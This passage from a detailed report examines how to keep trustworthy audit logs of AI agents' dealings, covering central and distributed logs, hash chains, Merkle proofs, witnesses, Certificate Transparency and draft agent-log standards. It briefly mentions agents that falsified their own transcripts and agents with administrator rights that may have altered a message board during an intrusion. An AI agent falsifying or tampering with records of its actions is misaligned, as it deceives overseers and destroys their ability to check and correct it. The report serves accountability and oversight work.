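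Settings also differ in whether anyone can compel the participants. An employer can give orders, and a regulator can withdraw a licence. Firms that have signed a contract can sue each other. Between strangers on the internet, the usual sanction is to stop dealing with someone.

That sanction is weak if B can close its account after a bad month and return under a new name, because its record will not follow it. Agents make this easier. Chan and colleagues note that a user can run a second agent for the same purpose as the first, perhaps with the same inputs and memory, so an investigator may have to combine the logs of both. It is therefore more useful to give a lasting identity to the operator, which may be a registered company, than to the agent.

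Finally, the participants may fall under different jurisdictions. If A, B and C are all in one country, a single court can order all three to produce their records. If they are in three countries, A may need orders from three courts, and one country's privacy law may restrict the disclosure of records to another country's court.

A single firm is a mostly closed setting, though a multinational still has to deal with several jurisdictions. In a licensed market, such as share trading, firms need permission to enter, and a regulator knows who they are and can compel them to comply. In a contractual consortium, firms agree to common rules but may be in different countries and can leave. On the open internet, anyone can join and easily create new identities, and no court or regulator has authority over everyone.

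Hewitt and de Jong's *Open Systems* describes systems like the open internet, whose parts have nothing in common except the ability to communicate and which have "no global objects". A central log would be a global object because every party would have to refer to it, so the parties would first have to agree to create one. *DAI betwixt and between* (1991) predicts that large open systems will become less centralised and that handling conflict will matter more. Hewitt's *Offices are Open Systems* (1987) proposes due process as a central activity when organisations process information. For the order of 500 units, this suggests that hearing B's and C's conflicting accounts fairly may matter as much as where the accounts are stored.

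These works describe how open systems behave, but they don't show that a central log in one would be illegitimate. The prediction was also only partly right. Chan and colleagues observe that a few companies dominate the market for rented computing power, so even agents with unrelated owners often run on those companies' machines.

### Nobody is entitled to everyone's reports

D can offer to store records, but the offer does not oblige anyone to accept. A national regulator could order the firms under its authority to report to D, but the order would not bind B's new supplier abroad. No existing body has the right to demand all the reports that a log covering every agent would need.

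The best reply is that people can be required to accept a duty in order to get something they want. Minsky and Ungureanu give the example of a shared database whose rules give each client a budget and deduct one unit per query. Nobody has to query the database, but anyone who wants its data has to accept the budget. Chan and colleagues suggest similar conditions for agents. A bank could refuse transactions from agents without an identifier from a trusted deployer, and a company that rents out computing power could ask its largest customers to prove that they keep suitable records. Similarly, C could refuse any order that B's agent had not reported to D.

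This could work well where a service is hard to do without. But it raises the same question of authority about whoever controls the service. If a large marketplace makes its users report to D, then D's authority comes from the marketplace's bargaining power, and B had no say in it. Chan and colleagues also worry that if useful services accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would feel strong pressure to choose those deployers, even ones that logged far too much or offered nothing suitable for the user's language.

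Several proposed measures could limit the pressure without requiring a body entitled to everyone's reports. Services could require identifiers only for risky activities, such as work with pathogens, and the law could place duties on businesses above a certain size and exempt individuals. Free tools could let people add a valid identifier without going through a large deployer. These tools would be modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. Courts could also treat operators more leniently if they had followed a recognised standard.

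Market access is also unlikely to produce a single log. If C insists on D and B's bank insists on a rival log-keeper, B must report to both, and an investigator must combine two central logs. The authority argument therefore succeeds against one log for everybody, but it does not rule out a log for everyone who uses a particular bank or marketplace, provided the bank or marketplace can explain why its choice of log-keeper is fair to the firms that must use it.

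### The log-keeper may have something to hide

Suppose D runs both the marketplace and the log, and a fault in D's software turns B's order for 500 into one for 5,000. D then holds the best evidence against itself, and could change the entry, claim to have lost it, or show A and C different versions. A milder form of this problem arose after the Hugging Face intrusion, when OpenAI held the transcripts of its own agents and chose the period that outside reviewers could examine.

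Outside checks can deal with much of this. B's signature on its report would expose any change that D made to it. If D has to return a signed receipt for every report, B can prove that D received one. Witnesses, outside parties that hold a short summary of the log, can expose a rewritten version. But none of these checks can make D hand over an entry. B's receipt might show that D was withholding something, but if B had kept no copy of the report, only D could say what was in it.

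Doing without a central authority doesn't remove the need to trust someone, as Minsky and Ungureanu's design illustrates. To enforce common rules without a central coordinator, they give each agent a controller, a separate program that sits between the agent and the network. When an agent sends a message, its controller checks the message against the rules and passes it to the recipient's controller with a hash of those rules. The recipient's controller accepts the message only if the hash matches that of its own rules.

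The hash helps honest controllers confirm that they are using the same rules. But a dishonest operator could alter its controller to attach the right hash and then ignore the rules. Minsky and Ungureanu therefore say that where people might cheat, somebody has to certify the controllers and the machines they run on. They recommend that a trusted authority run the controllers, which brings back a central body of a different kind.

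Relying on a central authority also slows messages. By the paper's estimate, controllers on the agents' own machines add about 2% to the time a message takes over a long-distance network. A central coordinator doubles that time, and controllers on a trusted authority's distant machines triple it, although sharing a controller can reduce this to double for two agents. These figures are based on assumed network speeds, and modern networks would give different ones. Still, the decentralised design loses its speed advantage when the participants don't trust one another.

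The trust argument is a good reason to check D's work, but a weak reason to have no D at all. Without D, A would depend on B's log, and B is even more likely than D to be a party to the dispute.

### The log-keeper learns too much

If every firm reports to D, D knows what each one pays, whom it buys from and when its orders begin to fall. If D also trades, it could use this information to compete with B. Firms already care about this kind of exposure. Chan and colleagues report that some cloud providers offer business customers language models with a promise not to log inputs or outputs, although one provider's version still allowed it to keep records for 72 hours.

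The danger to individuals may be greater. Chan and colleagues argue that as people use agents for more of their daily tasks, information about the agents becomes almost the same as information about the people. An agent that books medical appointments, pays bills and answers messages leaves a detailed record of its user's life. The agent may also be easier to monitor than the person, because most of its activity passes through the company that runs it. Governments or companies could use such records for unjustified surveillance.

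Encryption and split custody can reduce what any one body sees. D could store encrypted entries while a second organisation held the keys, so that neither could read the log alone. Chan and colleagues also mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data. They suggest varying access to logs separately by level of detail and by number of records. The detail could range from statistics about many users, to records without names, to records that identify a person. A requester might be allowed to open the whole log, only the results of an approved search, or only particular entries they have given a compelling reason to see. An independent adjudicator could decide on requests to identify someone.

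Each of these protections makes the central log less useful. If B and C encrypt the quantities they report, D can no longer catch a mismatch simply by comparing them. There are ways to prove facts about hidden data, but they add work for everyone. Encrypting an entry's content also does not hide who sent a message to whom, or when. If A's agent suddenly started messaging insolvency lawyers, D could guess that A was in financial trouble without reading the messages.

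So the reply works fairly well for commercial secrets but much less well for the log-keeper's power. Access rules protect people only while the log-keeper follows them and the law does not change. How much this matters depends on the size of the log. A log of orders between 40 firms in one trade gives its keeper some commercial leverage. Chan and colleagues say that monitoring all the customers of the few large computing providers would amount to monitoring much of society, and a universal log of agents' actions would raise the same concern. The US Consolidated Audit Trail had a regulator, a fixed purpose and only one kind of transaction to record, yet it still had to stop collecting customers' names.

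### One failure affects everyone

A central log can fail by going offline or by leaking. Minsky and Ungureanu call a central coordinator a bottleneck and a "dangerous single point of failure". They assume it takes two milliseconds to handle a message, which limits it to 500 messages a second for the whole group. In their design, each member has its own controller, so a group of *n* members could handle about 500*n* messages a second if all were equally busy. A very active agent could slow down everyone who shares a central coordinator, but with separate controllers it would slow down only its own controller and perhaps some of the agents it dealt with.

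But their coordinator has to process each message before the recipient gets it. A log-keeper can receive copies instead, so A and B could go on trading while D was offline and send their reports later, though the late reports would be less reliable. Capacity also depends mainly on money. The Consolidated Audit Trail took in almost five million events a second on average in 2024.

Replication, or keeping copies of the log in several places, can keep the log available during an outage, but it also makes a leak more likely because each extra copy gives attackers another place to look. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agents get permission to act, describes a complete log of agents' actions as a high-value target. Such a log might contain the full task, the agent's intermediate reasoning, personal data it retrieved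 and details of the permissions it held.

Separate logs are not necessarily safer. A small firm may have nobody whose job is to protect its log, while D could employ specialists. Suppose 50 firms keep their own logs and each has a 4% chance of a breach in a given year. Attackers would then get two firms' logs a year on average. If D kept all 50 logs and had a 1% chance of a breach that exposed them all, attackers would get half a firm's log a year on average. D would lose fewer logs on average whenever its chance of such a breach is lower than the average firm's.

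The average doesn't reflect that a breach of D's log would expose all 50 firms' records on the same day, already matched, which reveals more than 50 unconnected files would. D's log would also attract better attackers, so 1% may be too low. If the firms can cope with occasional small leaks but not with one that exposes the whole trade, they might reasonably choose separate logs even though more records would leak on average.

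Concentrated failure is a much stronger argument against a central log if the concern is leaks rather than outages. The outage argument is weak because D can keep copies and the firms can keep their own records. The best precaution against leaks is to send D less information, for example the quantity and the job's identifier without the agent's reasoning.

### The agents with most to hide stay outside

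An operator that plans to break the rules has little reason to join D's log. Chan and colleagues point out that people could avoid detection by downloading an agent and running it on their own hardware, or by building one from several companies' systems, none of which looks important enough to monitor. Conditions on market access don't fully prevent this evasion. An agent can use a website as a person would, without going through the channel meant for software, and it may be able to fake or steal the documents that prove someone is human. Large operations are harder to hide because they need a lot of computing power.

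Even firms willing to report to a central authority may have little information to give it. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions across all their systems to a responsible person.

But incomplete coverage is a problem for every voluntary scheme. An operator that refuses to report to a central authority can just as easily keep no log of its own and stay out of a shared ledger. Coverage is therefore no reason to prefer separate logs or a shared ledger to a central log. There is also some evidence that having several partial views of the same events helps fill the gaps.

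Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, study how a monitor can detect broken rules when it sees only some actions. They note that the authorities can't observe a black-market sale but can often detect the money laundering that follows. Similarly, D could infer that it is missing an order if C reports shipping 5,000 units and no member reports ordering them.

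Criado and Such tested the idea in a simulation of robots moving between offices. A rule forbids robots to enter an occupied office, and cameras cover only some of the corridors. Suppose the monitor knows where every robot starts. A robot then makes a move that no camera covers, and a camera records its next move, out of an office that another robot occupied at the start. The monitor can infer that the robot entered that office on the unseen move and so broke the rule.

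With cameras on 60% of the corridors, a monitor that used only direct observations detected 55% of the violations. When it also reconstructed unobserved moves, it identified the forbidden move in 71% of cases. In another 10%, it detected that a robot had broken the rule but could not identify the move.

The method helps much less when the robots have more choices. With about one corridor leading out of each office, reconstruction raised the share of violations identified from 51% to 98%. With corridors between every pair of offices, the share rose only from 42% to 49%, plus another 7% in which the exact move remained unknown. Agents on the internet have far more choices than these robots. The simulated robots also moved at random, whereas an operator with something to hide would look for the corridors without cameras. The monitor also had the total number of robots, which D would not have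 in an open setting.

Incomplete coverage is therefore a weakness of both central and distributed logs. But it undermines one argument for a central log, that firms should accept the loss of privacy because D's log will be the whole record. In an open setting, D's log will be incomplete, and most of the privacy loss would fall on firms that were willing to report honestly.

### What would remain if the log-keeper were honest

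If D never altered, hid or misused an entry, and everyone knew this, the argument from trust would disappear, along with the worry that D would use B's prices to compete with it. But a government could still demand the log, and a thief could steal it. The supplier abroad would still have no duty to report, and operators with something to hide would stay out. Authority, coverage and much of confidentiality are therefore arguments against any single record of everyone's dealings, while trust is an argument only against an unchecked keeper. Even an honest keeper would face the danger of concentrated failure, because it depends on how much information is in one place and how many copies exist.

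Solving one kind of problem often leaves the other unsolved. Surapani and colleagues describe BlockA2A, a design that anchors agents' records to a ledger so that several organisations can verify them without relying on a single custodian. This helps with trust, but they note that it does not solve how to match events across organisations. It also gives nobody a right to the foreign supplier's report.

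A law that forced every firm to report to D would settle D's authority within that country but make the problem of trust worse. Members of a voluntary log can leave if they suspect D of cheating, which gives D a reason to behave. Firms that must report by law can't leave, so D needs more outside checks as its authority grows.

How far each argument holds depends on the setting:

| Argument against a central log | Inside one firm | Licensed market | Contractual consortium | Open internet |
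|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority:** nobody is entitled to the reports | No; management can require them | No; they can be a condition of the licence | Only for non-members and firms that leave | Yes, for a log meant to cover everyone |
| **Trust:** the log-keeper may cheat | Mainly when outsiders rely on the log | Yes, unless others can check the log-keeper, since firms can't leave | Yes, unless members can check the log-keeper | Yes, unless outsiders can check the log-keeper |
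| **Confidentiality and power:** the log-keeper learns too much | Partly; staff and customers are still exposed | Partly; the law can limit what the log-keeper collects and uses | Yes, especially if members compete | Yes, and most strongly |
| **Concentrated failure:** one breach or outage affects all | Partly; the damage is mostly to one firm and its customers | Yes for leaks; copies help with outages | Yes for leaks, but only members' records are at risk | Yes, on the largest scale |
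| **Coverage:** those with most to hide stay outside | Little, if agents can act only through the firm's software | Little for licensed firms; more for unlicensed ones | Yes, for dealings with non-members | Yes, but equally for other voluntary schemes |

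## How can outsiders tell that a log has been changed, or shown differently to others?

Outsiders can check a log-keeper they don't trust by getting a short summary of the log before the log-keeper has a reason to change anything, and later testing whether the log still matches the summary. This works for a central body such as D and for a firm that keeps its own log. B's log is the harder case because B is a party to the dispute.

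### A chain of three entries

Suppose B's agent did order 5,000 units. B's log is a hash chain with three entries, so the hash beside each entry also covers the entries before it. The table uses invented four-character hashes to keep the example readable.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash if entry 2 has 500 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A requests 500 units | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2 | B orders 5,000 units from C | c071 | 5be4 |
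| 3 | C accepts the order | 88d2 | 19f0 |

When C's invoice arrives, an employee of B changes the order in entry 2 to 500. The stored hash, c071, no longer matches the entry, so the employee replaces c071 with 5be4 and 88d2 with 19f0, which makes the chain consistent again.

The employee would fail if B had sent the last hash, 88d2, to A on the evening of the order. A can't read B's entries from the hash. But when A later asks to see the log, B has to produce three entries that lead to 88d2, and it has no practical way to find any except the originals. One hash therefore protects every entry up to that point. B can still change later entries until it sends another hash, which gives it up to a day if it sends one each evening.

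Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source package by Brian Kuan that applies this method to AI agents. The package writes each tool call, data access or approval as a line in a chained file, which a customer can check without permission from the firm that supplied the agent. But that firm could delete an embarrassing day's entries and recalculate the hashes that follow. To guard against this, a witness outside the firm has to store the log's entry count and latest hash from time to time. The count shows which entry the hash belongs to.

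As Help Net Security points out, a witness run by the firm itself proves nothing to the firm's customers. Kuan has an interest in this argument because he hopes to fund his work by selling a witness service, but the case of B's employee shows that it is right. He says the package's users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

### Keys that an intruder cannot recover

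A machine may be offline for days between outside summaries. If an intruder takes it over in that time, every entry since the last summary is at risk. Forward-secure logging reduces this risk. The cryptographers Bellare and Yee first defined its aim, which is that an intruder should not be able to alter entries made before the break-in without detection.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, achieve this with message authentication codes. Such a code is a short tag calculated from a text and a secret key. Unlike with a signature, the key that makes the tag is also the key that checks it. B's logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere begin with the same secret key, *K*₀. The logging machine uses *K*₀ to tag the hash beside the first entry. It then calculates a new key by hashing the old one, erases the old one and repeats this after every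 entry:

*K*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*K*ⱼ)

An intruder who breaks in after entry 100 finds only the key for entry 101. Nobody knows a practical way to run the hash function backwards, so the intruder can't recover the key for entry 100 or any earlier one, and can't make valid tags for altered entries. The trusted machine still has *K*₀, so it can compute every key and check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey also derive a separate encryption key for each entry from its tag key, so the intruder can't read the old entries.

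The intruder can still delete entries, say 90 to 100, but can't make a valid replacement for entry 90, so the trusted machine will find the gap the next time it checks. Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography can only reveal a deletion. Preventing one takes something physical, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. From entry 101 onwards, the intruder has the current key and can log anything.

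Forward-secure keys might have helped the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face intrusion, who couldn't rule out that agents with administrator rights had altered the message board. If OpenAI had recorded the board's traffic in a forward-secure log, the reviewers could have checked the messages from before the agents gained those rights, but not the later ones.

The scheme protects an honest B from an intruder, but it does much less to protect A and C from B. A dishonest B could keep the old keys instead of erasing them, then use them to tag new versions of old entries. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the log-keeper may be dishonest from the first entry, so they rely on outside checks instead of keys that the log-keeper promises to erase.

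### Proving that one entry is in the log

To check one old entry in a simple hash chain against the latest hash, a reader has to process every later entry. Crosby and Wallach estimate that this takes about 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million events, while their prototype makes the same check with a 3-kilobyte proof.

They build on the Merkle tree, an older structure that hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash, the *root*, is left. Suppose B's log now has eight entries, and the order to C is entry 6. In the diagram, T(6) is the hash of entry 6, T(5–6) is the hash of T(5) and T(6) together, and T(1–8) is the root.

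```
                    T(1–8)
            ┌──────────┴──────────┐
         T(1–4)                T(5–8)
        ┌───┴───┐             ┌───┴───┐
     T(1–2)  T(3–4)        T(5–6)  T(7–8)
      ┌┴─┐    ┌┴─┐          ┌┴─┐    ┌┴─┐
    T(1) T(2) T(3) T(4)   T(5) T(6) T(7) T(8)
```

A change to any entry alters every hash above it, up to the root, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains. B signs the root together with the number of entries and gives this signed summary to outsiders.

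An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log behind a particular summary. Suppose C has B's signed summary and wants to check that entry 6 is an order for 5,000 units. B sends C the entry and three hashes: T(5), T(7–8) and T(1–4). C then makes four calculations:

1. Hash the entry to get T(6).
2. Hash T(5) and T(6) to get T(5–6).
3. Hash T(5–6) and T(7–8) to get T(5–8).
4. Hash T(1–4) and T(5–8) to get T(1–8).

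If the result matches the root in the summary, the order for 5,000 is in the log. If B had sent an order for 500 instead, B would have needed three other hashes that led to the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. C does this check without seeing the other seven entries, which may concern B's dealings with C's competitors.

The proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles in size, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. For a log of about a million entries (2²⁰), that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with 32-byte SHA-256 hashes. A log of the 154 trillion events that the US Consolidated Audit Trail took in during 2024 would need only 48 hashes, or about 1.5 kilobytes.

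### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof applies to only one version of the log. C also needs a *consistency proof*, which shows that today's version contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose C kept the summary that B signed when the log had six entries. The root was then the hash of T(1–4) and T(5–6). Two more entries have since arrived, and C has the new summary too. B sends C three hashes: T(1–4), T(5–6) and T(7–8). C hashes the first two together and checks the result against the old root:

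old root = *H*(T(1–4), T(5–6))

C then uses all three to calculate the new root:

new root = *H*(T(1–4), *H*(T(5–6), T(7–8)))

If both match, the first six entries are the same in both versions, because the same two hashes cover them. If B had changed entry 6 in between, T(5–6) would have changed too, and no set of hashes would produce both roots. B could refuse to send a proof and blame a technical fault. C couldn't then prove that B had cheated, but it would have good reason to stop relying on B's log.

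Crosby and Wallach's main advance was to reduce the work this check takes. In logs built on a simple chain, an auditor comparing two summaries had to examine every event between them. With the tree, the proof again grows only with the logarithm of the number of events in the log. On 2009 hardware, one processor core could log 1,750 events a second, or 10,500 if other machines did the signing. That would be ample for a broker like B, but far too slow for the Consolidated Audit Trail.

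B can also use the tree to prove that a search result is complete. If B labels each entry with the customer it concerns, A can ask for every entry labelled "A" and get a proof that B has left none of them out. The proof covers only the labels that B attached, so an entry that B mislabelled or never wrote would not appear.

### Two versions with valid proofs

B can pass all these checks and still equivocate by showing A and C different logs. Suppose B keeps two trees that are identical up to and including entry 5. Entry 6 is an order for 500 in the tree it shows A, and an order for 5,000 in the tree it shows C. B signs a root for each tree, so A and C each receive an inclusion proof that is valid for the root they were given. B can also give valid consistency proofs within each tree as it grows. A and C therefore can't tell from these proofs alone whether they have been shown the same log,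 and need to find that out another way.

A and C can check whether B has shown them different logs by exchanging the summaries B signed. If both summaries cover eight entries and the roots differ, B has signed two incompatible histories. A and C can show both summaries to anyone, and B's only defence would be that somebody stole its signing key. If A's summary covers six entries and C's covers eight, they can ask B for a proof that the two are consistent, which B can't produce because the histories split at entry 6. A and C don't have to show each other any entries, and each summary is small enough to attach to an ordinary message.

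Once B has shown A and C different versions of entry 6, it also can't reconcile them later, so it has to maintain both trees and make sure that A and C never compare what they received. Crosby and Wallach therefore want anyone who receives a summary to pass it on immediately to several auditors, for example through a gossip protocol, in which computers regularly swap what they have seen. It is enough for one auditor to check each summary. The log-keeper could also publish each summary somewhere that everyone looks, for example by anchoring it on a blockchain.

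But A and C may have no contact, because B is a broker and brokers often prefer that their customers and suppliers don't know each other. A and C then need a witness between them.

### How many witnesses have to be honest?

A witness stores the latest summary of B's log that it has signed. When B presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the two and signs the new summary only if the proof is valid. A and C accept only summaries that the witness has signed. An honest witness that has signed the version with 500 will not sign the version with 5,000, so B can't get both versions accepted. The witness stores well under a kilobyte and doesn't see B's entries, although it does learn how quickly the log is growing.

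If B has bribed the only witness, the protection is gone. If that witness goes offline, B can't get any new summaries signed. A more robust rule is that readers accept a summary once *k* out of *n* witnesses have signed it. How many dishonest witnesses the rule can tolerate follows from counting signatures. To deceive A and C, B needs *k* signatures on each version, or 2*k* in all. An honest witness signs only one version, while a witness that colludes with B signs both. If *f* witnesses collude, B can collect at most (*n* − *f*) + 2*f* signatures, which is *n* + *f*. B therefore fails if

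2*k* > *n* + *f*, or equivalently *f* < 2*k* − *n*.

With five witnesses, this gives:

| Signatures required | Colluding witnesses the rule can tolerate | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 0 |

If a simple majority of three of the five witnesses is enough, B needs only one accomplice. B can show one version of the log to two of the honest witnesses and another version to the other two, while the accomplice approves both. Requiring all five means that one honest witness is enough to stop B, but also that any one witness can halt the log. Requiring four of five is a reasonable compromise.

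The calculation also assumes that witnesses fail or cheat independently. Five witnesses that belong to one company or store their signing keys with the same cloud provider may in practice protect A no better than one. B can also still show A an old summary that the witnesses signed before recent entries were added. A can guard against this by requiring a date with each witness's signature and rejecting summaries more than, say, a day old.

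### Certificate Transparency

The largest system using these methods protects websites. When a browser connects to a site, the site proves its identity with a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a domain name or network address. A browser trusts many authorities, and any of them can technically issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates.

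Certificate Transparency was a response to that attack. It makes false certificates easier to discover, though it doesn't stop an authority from issuing them. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends the details to several public logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. The authority puts these receipts in the certificate, and many browsers refuse to connect to a site whose certificate lacks receipts from at least two logs. Site owners can search the logs for certificates in their names and report any they didn't request.

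The logs now receive billions of certificates a year. Certificate authorities cooperate because an unlogged certificate is of little use to a customer whose visitors use those browsers. C could likewise insist on log receipts from B's agent, but it has far less bargaining power than a browser maker and might lose the business.

In September 2025 the logs revealed a serious mistake that could have been found much earlier. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses that address for a public service that millions of devices use to look up websites. Someone who had one of the certificates and its private key, and who could intercept the traffic, could have impersonated the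 service to devices that trusted Fina.

Fina issued the first certificate in February 2024. It revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour of issuing them, but others stayed valid for weeks or months, and three were still valid at the start of September 2025. The certificates were in public logs all along, yet more than 18 months passed before outsiders reported them. Fina told Cloudflare that it had issued them for internal testing and entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome didn't trust Fina by default, though Microsoft did.

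Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the certificates, because it runs some of the public logs and offers customers a service that warns them about certificates issued in their names. Cloudflare admits to three failures in its own monitoring. Its system didn't send alerts for certificates that named a network address instead of a domain. It had too little filtering to cope with the large number of certificates issued for its names. And because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't switched them on for all of its domains. Cloudflare then mishandled two reports to its vulnerability programme and acted only after a message appeared on a public mailing list. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* also says that Cloudflare missed the certificates.

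The logs were very useful once people looked at them. Cloudflare had a list of nine of the certificates 15 minutes after it declared an incident. It then searched the logs for unauthorised certificates for all its other names and found none. But it was lucky that the certificates had been logged at all. Most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service don't insist on logged certificates, so Fina could have left these ones out of the logs without breaking anything.

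Publishing a log doesn't mean that anyone will read it. Under Crosby and Wallach's definition, a log isn't tamper-evident if its keeper knows that nobody will check an entry, because the keeper can then change that entry without being caught. A and C are the best readers of the entries about the order for 500 units, because A knows what it asked for and C knows what it received. Their software could compare B's entries with their own every hour and alert a person only to a mismatch. This would avoid the flood of alerts that led Cloudflare to leave some of its monitoring off.

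### SCITT, a general standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has extended the idea behind Certificate Transparency to other kinds of record. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 as the standards-track RFC 9943, describes an architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The examples all come from software supply chains, such as a vendor's list of a product's components, but the log can store records without interpreting their contents, so an order between agents could in principle go through the same steps.

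B would first write and sign a statement that it had ordered 5,000 units from C. B would then submit this *signed statement* to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service checks B's signature and applies its *registration policy*, the rules for what it accepts. For example, it might accept statements only from registered companies. If the statement passes, the service adds it to the log and returns a *receipt*. A SCITT receipt is stronger than the signed timestamp in Certificate Transparency because it contains a signed inclusion proof. The sample receipt in the standard is for the last entry in a log of eight and has three hashes, like the proof for entry 6 above. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt without contacting the service.

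The log must also contain the registration policy, and the service must keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the checks it made on each statement. If B complained that the service had rejected its statements while accepting a competitor's, an auditor could look up the policy in force at the time and test whether the service had followed it for the statements it accepted.

B can keep the order private from the service by signing and registering only a hash of it. It can also register one statement with several services and collect a receipt from each, so no single service has to be the authority for everyone. This suits the open settings where a central log is hardest to justify. A reader still has to trust at least one of the services that issued the receipts.

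In the SCITT standard, Birkholz and colleagues require the log to be append-only and the same for everyone, but receipts only have to support inclusion proofs, and support for consistency proofs is optional. The standard does not cover the choice of data structure or the review of its security. A firm choosing a SCITT service should therefore ask who compares the service's summaries over time and between customers, and what happens if someone steals the service's signing key. The standard allows the service to go back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. That may be the right way to recover, but to an outsider with an old summary it would look the same as rewriting the log, so the service would have to announce and explain it.

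Birkholz and colleagues also say that a registered statement can be false, and that a company can choose which statements to register. To counter selective registration, they say readers should reject any statement that has no receipt from a service they trust.

### Drafts for agent logs

SCITT is not specific to AI agents, but several people have proposed agent-specific formats in Internet-Drafts, which are not standards. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, it expires within six months unless its author renews it, and every draft carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress".

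*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is the most detailed of these proposals. The current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Its heading lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, but this is Sharif's intention. The IETF's page for the first version, from March, classes it as an individual draft and lists neither an intended status nor a part of the IETF responsible for it.

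Each record in the format has twelve required fields, including the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. One field shows whether the software wrote the record before or after the action. If an agent's request is refused, a record written beforehand is better evidence that a check took place. At the end of a session, the software hashes all the record hashes together into a single session hash. Sharif estimates that chaining and signing add about two milliseconds to each record, so the added time is unlikely to be the obstacle.

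The protection against a dishonest operator is mostly optional. Signatures are optional, and the signing key is normally the agent's own, so B could sign a new version of the chain as easily as the old one. Sharif recommends that operators store the session hash in a separate append-only system, and that a component other than the agent write the records in more sensitive deployments. In the implementation notes, Sharif also suggests giving a compliance team or an outside auditor control of the append-only copy. These are good recommendations, but B could ignore them, keep everything on its own machines and rewrite a whole session, as the employee rewrote the three-entry chain, while still following every mandatory rule.

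The format also lets the operator delete personal data by replacing the record with a *tombstone*, which contains the reason for the deletion and the original record's hash, so that the rest of the chain can still be verified. Outsiders can see that a record has been deleted, but the operator supplies the reason, and nothing in the chain shows whether it is true. If B replaced its order to C with a tombstone and cited a privacy request, A and C would know that B had removed an entry, but not whether anyone had asked it to.

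AGTP-LOG, a draft that the IETF (2026) posted in May, follows SCITT more closely. The platform that runs the log signs each statement, so an agent can't forge its own record. This would help against agents like those that falsified their transcripts in July. It helps less against the platform's owner, who has the signing key. Witnesses and monitors would expose equivocation, but the draft leaves their roles to a later version.

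Other drafts are at a similar stage. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, deal with work that one agent passes to another. They updated their individual draft on 7 September, and it expires on 11 March 2027. Sato (2026), in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes records for regulators to inspect, in a version that expires on 24 November 2026. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, address how to show that a recorded conversation matches what the agent did. The February version of their draft was due to expire on 29 August. A firm that adopts any of these formats now will probably have to change its software if the format changes or the draft lapses. In the meantime, it can start sending signed summaries to an outside witness, since that doesn't depend on which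 format becomes standard.

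## How can separately kept logs be joined into one account?

Outside checks can show that B has not changed its log, but an investigator still has three separate logs of the same order. To join them, the investigator has to work out which events came first, what each firm passed to the next, and which entries belong to the same job. The firms can make this much easier without a central log by adding a few things to their messages.

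### Why timestamps are not enough

The obvious method is to sort all the entries by time, but each firm takes the time from its own computers, whose clocks drift. A clock that runs slow by 50 parts per million, which is ordinary for a cheap quartz crystal, loses more than four seconds a day. Most computers correct their clocks using a time server, but only if somebody has configured them properly.

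Even financial firms sometimes report mismatched times for the same event. The EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, compares the times that the two sides of a share trade report and allows a difference of one second. In ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), some pairs differed by up to seven seconds, which ESMA attributes to network delays. Others differed by about an hour, which it attributes to badly synchronised clocks. A mistake over summer time would also produce a one-hour difference.

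Suppose B's clock is five seconds slow and the other two are right:

| Event | Time in the firm's log | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| A sends its request | 10:00:05 | 10:00:05 |
| B receives the request | 10:00:01 | 10:00:06 |
| B sends its order to C | 10:00:03 | 10:00:08 |
| C receives the order | 10:00:09 | 10:00:09 |

When the entries are sorted by their logged times, B seems to have placed the order two seconds before A asked for anything. An investigator might wrongly suspect B of inventing the order.

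### Order without clocks

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed in 1978 how to order events without relying on clocks. He defined a relation called *happened-before*, written →, with three rules:

1. If the same party does *a* and then *b*, then *a* → *b*.
2. If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, then *a* → *b*.
3. If *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, then *a* → *c*.

A sent its request before B received it (second rule). B received the request before sending the order (first rule), assuming B's log lists its own events in the right sequence. B sent the order before C received it (second rule). It follows that A sent its request before C received the order (third rule), regardless of B's slow clock.

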